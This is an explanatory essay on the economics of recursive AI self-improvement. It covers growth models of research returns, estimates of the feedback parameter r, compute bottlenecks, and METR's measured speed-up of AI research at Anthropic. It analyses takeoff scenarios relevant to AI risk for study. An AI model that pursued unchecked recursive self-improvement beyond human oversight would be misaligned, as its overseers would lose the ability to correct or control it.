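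Two people who disagree about takeoff can use Bostrom's formula to find out whether they disagree about effort or difficulty. But the formula doesn't predict anything until someone measures both. If an AI improves slowly, people can always say afterwards that recalcitrance was high. Bostrom also combined all kinds of effort into a single quantity, whereas Yudkowsky wanted separate curves because he expected adding ten researchers to have very different effects from making one researcher ten times faster.

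### Six domains of algorithmic progress

MIRI soon tried to collect some of the missing data. On 2 August 2013, it published *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a study by visiting researcher Katja Grace. The study examined how much better algorithms had become at using a fixed amount of hardware. MIRI's announcement said it was meant to help explain intelligence explosion microeconomics.

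Her overall estimate, that better algorithms had contributed at least half as much as better hardware, hides large differences between domains:

| Domain | Progress up to 2013 |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 5% to 15% a year in competitions |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it from hardware |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades |
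| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades |
| Scheduling and similar problems (mixed integer programming) | Some programs doubled in speed every year |
| Physics simulation | Roughly half of the gains came from hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks |

Grace counts chess and Go as one domain. The chess figures can be used to check the comparison with Deep Blue. If software added about 25 points a year, it would have added about 275 between 1997 and 2008, less than half of the roughly 640 that the comparison implies. Grace's split between hardware and software is also rough, but it covers many programs, not just two.

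Her sample also favoured fields with fast progress. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found that about half of the 113 algorithm families they examined had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in quite new ways. Grace's averages are therefore a poor guide to any one field. The averages are also old, and AI Impacts, a research project Grace went on to lead, warns that its summary of the study has no data after 2013 and that machine learning has sped up since.

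The study has a more basic limit as a test of Yudkowsky's programme, because Grace measured progress per year rather than per unit of research effort. Steady progress could mean that each gain took the same amount of work, or that gains became harder while more people worked on them. Only the first would be encouraging for a self-improving AI.

### Objections to the report

The report opens with three values of k, which can suggest that one number describes returns at every level of ability. Critics object that returns could be high for an AI below the human level, low near it and high again above it. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this, writing that the evidence showed no single law of growth and that a full model should include many possible curves. He also thought some irregularity was likely somewhere, though he saw no reason to expect one just above the human level. The objection still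 weakens any argument that extends one curve from apes to superintelligence. It matters less for the narrower question of whether an AI near today's level could begin a sustained rise.

One reader doubted the comparison with a chain reaction, because by the same reasoning the investor with the highest rate of return should own the world by now. Yudkowsky replied that humans had in effect taken over the world from other species. He added that countries such as China can catch up with richer ones by importing knowledge. The reader accepted the point about humans but still knew of no investor who had taken over.

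The lack of a unit is a harder problem. A commenter on LessWrong complained that the report never explains why intelligence should have a numerical scale, or what a "linear increase" in it would mean. Another asked for the units of optimization power and a typical human value. Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered either, though he had conceded in the report that the size of a target in a search space "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". The choice of unit matters, since changing it in the chess example turned a logarithm into a square root. One way around the problem is to ask when an AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as designing a better chip. Those dates don't depend on the unit, and people need to know them in order to prepare.

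The last common criticism is that nobody estimated the curves. Yudkowsky said that his model made only "vague qualitative predictions", but he defended it as better than a precise forecast from the wrong kind of evidence. One reader suggested that a few months of simple simulations by a summer student might reveal the weak points sooner than a PhD thesis. Fitting even a simple curve, though, would have required figures for both research effort and its results. The report comes closest to providing both for Intel, whose spending on research and factories had grown exponentially while the power of its chips had grown faster, but it gives no growth rate for the spending.

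## Returns to research effort in later growth models

Yudkowsky wanted curves that relate investment to ability, and economists already had a standard one. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

dA/dt = δ R<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

Economists call this an idea production function. A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency, or how much work a program can do with a given amount of computing power. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and the constant δ only sets the scale.

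The exponents λ and β describe two ways research gets less productive. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and λ, which is at most 1, is lower when they duplicate more. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produce half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

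Jones's equation explains why growth can stay nearly exponential for long periods, which Hanson had only observed. Suppose population growth makes R rise at a steady rate. If A grows too fast, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers arrive, and growth slows. If A grows too slowly, the extra researchers speed it up again. A's growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times that of R, for any positive λ and β. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that gradual growth requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Jones's model doesn't require this as long as the researchers come from outside the loop, but Yudkowsky's point applies again once the technology itself supplies them.

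### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across several industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling sharply. Doubling computer chip density at the usual pace had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

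These findings show that β is above zero, but an intelligence explosion depends on the ratio λ/β, which later writers call r. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some twenty times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. Income per person in the United States doubles about every 35 years, which gives an r of about 0.4. Ideas got much harder to find in both cases, but r is above 1 only for chips.

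### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI replaces the researchers and the amount of hardware, C, stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Since p = 1 + β(r − 1), p and r always fall on the same side of 1 but usually differ. The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it from past data, before AI does any of the work.

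If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, then β is 0.83, p is 1.17, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + …, or about 9.2, times as long as the first. If r is 0.8 instead, β is 1.25, p is 0.75, and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before.

| Gain in efficiency | Time at r = 1.2 | Time at r = 1 | Time at r = 0.8 |
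|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 4.0 | 5 | 7.3 |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 6.3 | 10 | 25 |
| About a million times (20 doublings) | 8.3 | 20 | 164 |
| Unlimited | 9.2 | never | never |

At first, the pace matters more than whether r is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, software becomes 32 times as efficient in four months at r = 1.2 and in a little over seven at r = 0.8. Progress would be extremely fast in either case. The timing also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the explosion at r = 1.2 takes about 18 initial doubling times instead of nine.

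In Yudkowsky's 2008 model, emulated researchers run on the chips they design. The model is a special case of this equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0, because every doubling takes the same amount of the researchers' own time. The chip figures from Bloom and colleagues suggest a β of about 0.2. That lengthens the explosion only from three years to about three and a half, so the growing difficulty of chip design is a weak objection to his model.

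Ord points out that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers rises but none of them gets smarter. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that would yield more. Because they hold intelligence fixed, the models resemble Hanson's economy of copied minds more than Yudkowsky's AI that redesigns itself.

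### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research but had no new hardware. They argued that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would be much faster even before any feedback loop made it accelerate.

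To find out whether it would then accelerate, they estimated r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers, and got estimates from 1 to 4. They concluded that r is probably above 1, and that the first AI able to automate the whole process could lead to far more advanced systems within months.

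That range covers very different outcomes. At r = 1, growth is a steady exponential. At r = 4, with λ = 1, efficiency becomes infinite within two and a half initial doubling times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other estimates, by Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Ho and Whitfill:

| Field | Estimated by | Central estimate of r | Range |
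|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The estimate of r also depends on what counts as progress and as effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes both software efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, so r is exactly 1. It also cites estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, those figures would put r between 0.4 and 2.1.

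Another problem is that growth rates reveal only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose r is 0.8 because human researchers duplicate a lot of work, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.625. If AI researchers became twice as fast instead of twice as numerous, they would duplicate no more work than before, so the rate of progress would double, as if λ were 1, and r would be 1.6. If Yudkowsky was right that extra researchers are no substitute for faster ones, estimates of r from the number of human researchers could be too low for AI. But this assumes that experiments speed up with the researchers.

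### Can more thinking replace more computing?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Eth and Davidson considered two resulting obstacles to an explosion. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They thought an explosion might happen anyway, because better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

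Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the first obstacle. They modelled research effort as a combination of computing power and labour, where labour includes thinking by both people and AIs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two start out equally important and labour then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and not quite twofold if σ is 0.5, in which case no amount of labour could more than double it.

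The condition for an explosion changes accordingly:

| Substitution between labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is larger than β, so r is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | Labour's share of research effort, times λ, is larger than β |
| σ below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu considered the last condition fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. If labour and computing are poor substitutes for each other, a high r does not help cause one.

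To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and computing from 2014 to 2024 at four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their method relies on companies buying more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If computing per employee rises by a larger percentage than the relative price of labour, σ is above 1.

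Their first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. In the second, they measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, because they reasoned that companies need larger experiments as their models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

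Both answers reflect the same events. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. The data can't show whether researchers need full-size experiments or just units of computing.

The figures are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing went to research, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a change in the ratio over time could. The fixed ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments in their data never changes, which they acknowledged could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate, that experiments took about 90% of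 OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

The first estimate is not secure either. It fell to 0.89 when the researchers calculated the price of computing in another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it moves σ from above 1, where an explosion is possible, to below 1, where it is implausible. The margin of error includes 1, so the calculation leaves the question open.

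Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt Eth and Davidson's way around the bottleneck. An algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient makes the largest models twice as efficient too, so researchers who test ideas at the scale of the new models can run no more tests than before. They could test more ideas if they learned to predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller ones. That may be difficult, since the transformer's advantage over the older design was much smaller in small models than in large ones.

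In 2008, Hanson said that "muting effects" usually keep feedback loops from exploding, but he did not measure them. These models represent them as β and the limit on computing power. Yudkowsky expected an AI to find its way around slow equipment, which in these models depends on how much it can learn from a small experiment. Both positions are now specific enough to test, but the existing data favours neither.

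### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli sees a more fundamental fault in the basic equation, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky had made a similar point by comparing four chimpanzees with one human.

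Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, just as hot dogs remain the limit in Yudkowsky's 2013 example when buns become free. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

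Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that each year AI does about 2.5 times as much work with the same computing power, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli's estimate of r for capability starts with the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR judges length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The length AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and most of the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. These figures give an r of 3.45.

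He then sampled 200,000 combinations of plausible input values. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the combinations, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

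Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data is too weak and too old. His model omits the computing power used in experiments, which Whitfill and Wu found might prevent an explosion. It also leaves out fully automated research, because it assumes that some tasks always need people. If an AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task.

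The capability estimate, an r of 3.45, may also be less secure than it appears, because it assumes that METR's tasks represent the range of tasks in AI research. Ord points out that the length of task an AI can manage could rise to infinity if it became perfectly reliable at one kind of routine computer work. Such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples, in which case a research laboratory would still need people for some of the most important work.

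### Measuring the whole loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a more general approach, with a model in which the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

1. The return to research effort, which is r.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
3. The percentage by which AI becomes more capable when software becomes 1% more efficient.

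Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is above 1. In the simplest models, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers, so the second and third numbers multiply to 1 and only r matters. In practice, greater efficiency could help more than this, by producing an AI with much better ideas, or less, by producing one that is better only at tasks that were not holding up research.

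Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which allows a rough calculation. If r is 1, progress accelerates by itself once each one-point gain on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point, which is probably somewhat high for the period it covers, though the gain seems to be growing. A company can apply this test without defining intelligence, which had been a major obstacle for Yudkowsky's 2013 programme.

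The same paper adds loops that run through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. The model adds the strengths of the software and economic loops, so a software loop of 0.6 and economic loops of 0.5 together exceed the threshold of 1, though neither does alone. Growth of this kind is much closer to Hanson's forecast of growth across a whole economy. It would also be slower than an explosion in software alone, because people would have to build the chips.

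### What an estimate near 1 can predict

In power-law models, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a definite time. Ord shows that this is a feature of the chosen equation. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, and the pattern continued, its growth would accelerate forever without capability ever reaching infinity. The same could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

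The more important problem for forecasting is that returns over a limited range cannot show whether an explosion will continue, because that depends on the returns at every higher level of capability, where there is no data. An r above 1 today is some evidence for a runaway process and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but Ord thinks this evidence is limited unless there is good reason to trust the shape of the curve. Noisy measurements weaken it further when the estimates are close to 1, as many of these are.

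Growth with an r of 1.07 is close to exponential. With λ = 1, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 8.2 initial doubling times, compared with ten under exponential growth. Ord also considers AI that makes research ten times faster without any further acceleration. He thinks ten years' worth of progress every year would be dangerous even without rising returns.

### Thresholds and insights

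If λ and β are constant, r is the same for an AI far below human ability as for one far above it, so the equation cannot represent the threshold in Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast. Tadepalli's model comes closer to a threshold because AI contributes little until it can do a large share of the tasks, but the change is gradual.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows the strength of the loop to vary, though mostly in the direction that Hanson would expect. Suppose an AI depends on two processes that each use half its computing power, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power that process needs to nothing, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate and then slow down, in what the paper calls a "growth spurt". It could speed up again if the AI learned to improve the other process, so a series of spurts might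 look somewhat like Yudkowsky's cascades. But the model does not predict when one improvement will make the next one possible.

The models also leave out competition. Most have a single level of technology for the whole field. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own level, but the companies in their equation don't learn from one another. A high r is therefore compatible with both Yudkowsky's single dominant project and Hanson's many rivals who share their discoveries.

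Insights are harder to add to a growth model, because a smooth function turns a few large discoveries into steady progress. For example, one of Tadepalli's four sources for the pace of efficiency progress is an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that excludes the transformer and the better balance between model size and data, which leaves a gain of only 2.6 times in eleven years. Used alone, this estimate would put r for efficiency at about 0.1, while his other three sources give values between about 1.1 and 1.4. Whether past returns look explosive can therefore depend on how an analyst treats one or two discoveries, and an estimate of r does not show whether automated researchers will find another as large.

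## Measured speed-ups in AI research and what they show about returns

Nearly all the estimates of r come from years when people did the research. AI has since taken over much of the work at the companies that build it, so the feedback loop may now show up in the data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

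These figures show that AI does a lot of the work, but not that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

### A fixed boost and a growing one

If AI permanently multiplies a laboratory's research effort by a constant factor, progress speeds up at first. But the researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace falls back to what it was. The laboratory stays ahead of where it would have been by a fixed amount. The faster pace lasts only if AI's boost keeps growing.

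The table shows the results for r = 1 in a laboratory whose software efficiency and research effort would each triple every year without AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same growth rates. Progress is given as the number of years it would have taken without AI.

| AI's boost to research effort | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 times | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
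| Starts at 2 times, grows with the square root of software efficiency | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts at 1.1 times, grows in proportion to software efficiency | 2 | 6 | 18 |

All three laboratories make two years' worth of progress in the first year, so the total can't show which kind of boost a laboratory has, but the change in its pace during the year could. With the fixed boost, the pace falls from 4 times the old pace to 1.3 times over the twelve months. In the last row, it climbs from 1.1 times to 3.3 times.

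The middle row behaves like Fermi's pile below its threshold. A 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 0.5%, which eventually brings a further gain of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. The multiplication factor, k, is therefore 0.5, and the loop multiplies each gain that people make by 1/(1 − k), or two. Progress settles at twice the pace it would have without the loop, but it would slow down if people stopped adding researchers and computers. In the last row, k is 1, so the pace never settles.

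### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of a real laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, and together did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the benchmark scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

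METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of setting up the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

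When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of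 life".

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The benchmark trend is therefore the most visible part of METR's case, but METR relied more on evidence it could not publish.

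The same data also supported different public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

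### A jump or a steeper line

One unusually good model can also lift scores above an old trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, could explain the results from the public models alone, with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation.

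They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. dprkay suspected that the pace had been about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and had reached twice that rate only recently. A strengthening loop would produce a pace that rises during the year. But the error bars are wide, and dprkay acknowledged that the whole bend might be noise.

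Benchmark scores have accelerated before, when AI was doing much less of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so a new training method can speed up progress for years without AI accelerating its own development.

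Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to give better ones. Several other accelerating curves also fit those three measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

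### Why the slope is not r

Epoch AI scores a mathematics index, which uses the same scale as its main index, by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On a typical question, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The size of a point is therefore a convention. A rise from 150 to 160 need not take as much research as a rise from 130 to 140, or help as much with further research.

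The index also doesn't measure either of the growth rates used to calculate r. Its scores rise with larger training runs as well as better software, and they leave out research effort. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year and now grows ninefold each year. If research effort still triples every year, r is 2. If effort also grows ninefold, r is 1, and if it grows 81-fold, r is 0.5. All three cases could produce the same benchmark scores.

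Reports of enormous productivity gains can mislead readers who take them as evidence of an intelligence explosion, because for a given amount of progress, the more research AI added, the less each unit of research achieved.

### How much extra research did it take?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) reached a similar number by a different method in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

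Cotra started from a doubled rate of overall progress. Capability comes from better software and larger training runs, and only software had sped up, so it had to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. After several months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are also harder to find. She therefore guessed that today's increase in labour was about tenfold.

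The match with the Slack polls is less impressive than it looks, because her answer depends heavily on the share of research effort attributed to labour. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise about fourfold if its share is two-thirds, sixfold if it is half, and sixteenfold if it is a third.

Her first step also depends on how much of past progress came from software. If half of it did, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and by Cotra's rule labour would have to rise ninefold. If nine-tenths did, software would have to improve only about 2.1 times as fast, and labour would have to rise about 4.5-fold.

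In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses METR's result to reconsider each link of the loop. He now thinks the first link, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had thought. About two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced far more labour than he expected.

He changed his mind only slightly about the second link, from more labour to more research effort. The doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but it does not test the milder view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

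Davidson thinks the last link, from more effort to better AI, is also a bit stronger than he had believed. He points out that people who doubt AI's role have to raise their estimate of this link further to explain the faster progress. They can avoid this only if other inputs, such as hiring, also sped up. This exception may matter, because one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

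If the faster pace has settled and AI alone caused it, the pace is roughly 1/(1 − k), where k is the strength of the loop. A pace of 1.9 gives a k of 0.47, and METR's confidence interval gives a range of 0.33 to 0.64. The estimate for all developers, 1.4, gives 0.29. If AI caused only 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, k falls from 0.47 to 0.42. If only software sped up, by a factor of 2.5 to 3, k is 0.6 to 0.67.

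*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates a 9% gain in research productivity per index point, against the 15% needed, which implies a similar k of about 0.6. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains had not reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

These values of k could be too high or too low. Part of the acceleration may come from a fixed boost that will fade, in which case the true k is lower. If k is still rising as AI takes over more tasks, the pace still lags behind it, and the true k is higher.

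### Evidence beyond the benchmarks

Companies can train their models to do well on benchmarks, and the gains may not carry over to other work. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that the best models get few questions wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

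In "Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?" (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public data from computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. A new theorem or software flaw counts as a discovery whether or not a company trained a model to find it.

Such records are better evidence of what AI can do than of returns on reinvestment. Finding a flaw in a web browser does not make AI better at AI research. Discoveries in algorithms are the most relevant of the three, since some of them make AI cheaper to train or run. But the number of discoveries depends on how many people are looking and how much computing power they use, so it could rise even as returns fall.

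METR had tried a narrower test in April, when it sorted human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest has a fixed goal, so progress can be measured by the time needed to reach it. But its scale is tiny, and an improvement may not help a large model.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then at AI research. The researchers disagreed about where automation would lead, and those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

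Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share may not be representative, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly among those who had published on self-improvement. The interviews also took place before the period in which METR measured the acceleration, so they record researchers' expectations rather than their explanations of the acceleration.

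### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, gave the sceptical reading in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but argues that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, that they may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down, and that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing gains in real work.

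Whether gains appear to diminish depends partly on the axes. Suppose ability rises as the fifth root of effort, so that doubling it takes 32 times as much effort. Plotted against effort, ability seems to level off on ordinary axes but forms a straight line on logarithmic ones. If effort grows exponentially, ability plotted against time is also an exponential curve. The unit matters too, since dprkay notes that a steady rise on the index goes with exponential growth in the length of task that an AI can complete. Yudkowsky had run into the same problem with chess ratings and winning odds in 2013.

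Naam's estimate of the loop does not depend on the axes in this way, because the multiplication factor compares one percentage gain in software efficiency with the further percentage gain it brings. Any scale used to measure ability at the step between the two gains cancels out.

A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a k of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise a settled pace by only 11% to 25%. METR's main estimates and the figure of 1.4 for all developers are well above that. Naam could still be right if most of the acceleration came from something other than AI, or if it fades. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would also be consistent with his view. He wrote before METR published the scores of the unreleased models, and he said that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

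METR's result, a k of about 0.5, is several times higher than his estimate, but it weakens his broader conclusion less because a loop with that k still depends on people to supply more researchers and chips.

### Patel's case for a fast takeoff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026) answered critics of an earlier essay. One critic used AI at work every day and had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He argued that AI research is one of the exceptions, because computers can check so many of its results, and that narrow progress there would lead to AI that is better in general.

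Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is finding a measure that an AI cannot game and collecting the data for it. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that improvements in learning tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful in many other fields.

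Patel drew on his study with Han to argue that an AI able to do AI researchers' jobs could improve its own data. He said the main improvements in data had come from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. Because the gains from filtering are limited, his argument depends on synthetic data continuing to work well.

His answers mainly give reasons to think that AI can take over AI research, and give much less evidence about how quickly the research gets harder. A computer can check in minutes whether a new training method works, but the next method may still take ten times as long to find as the last one.

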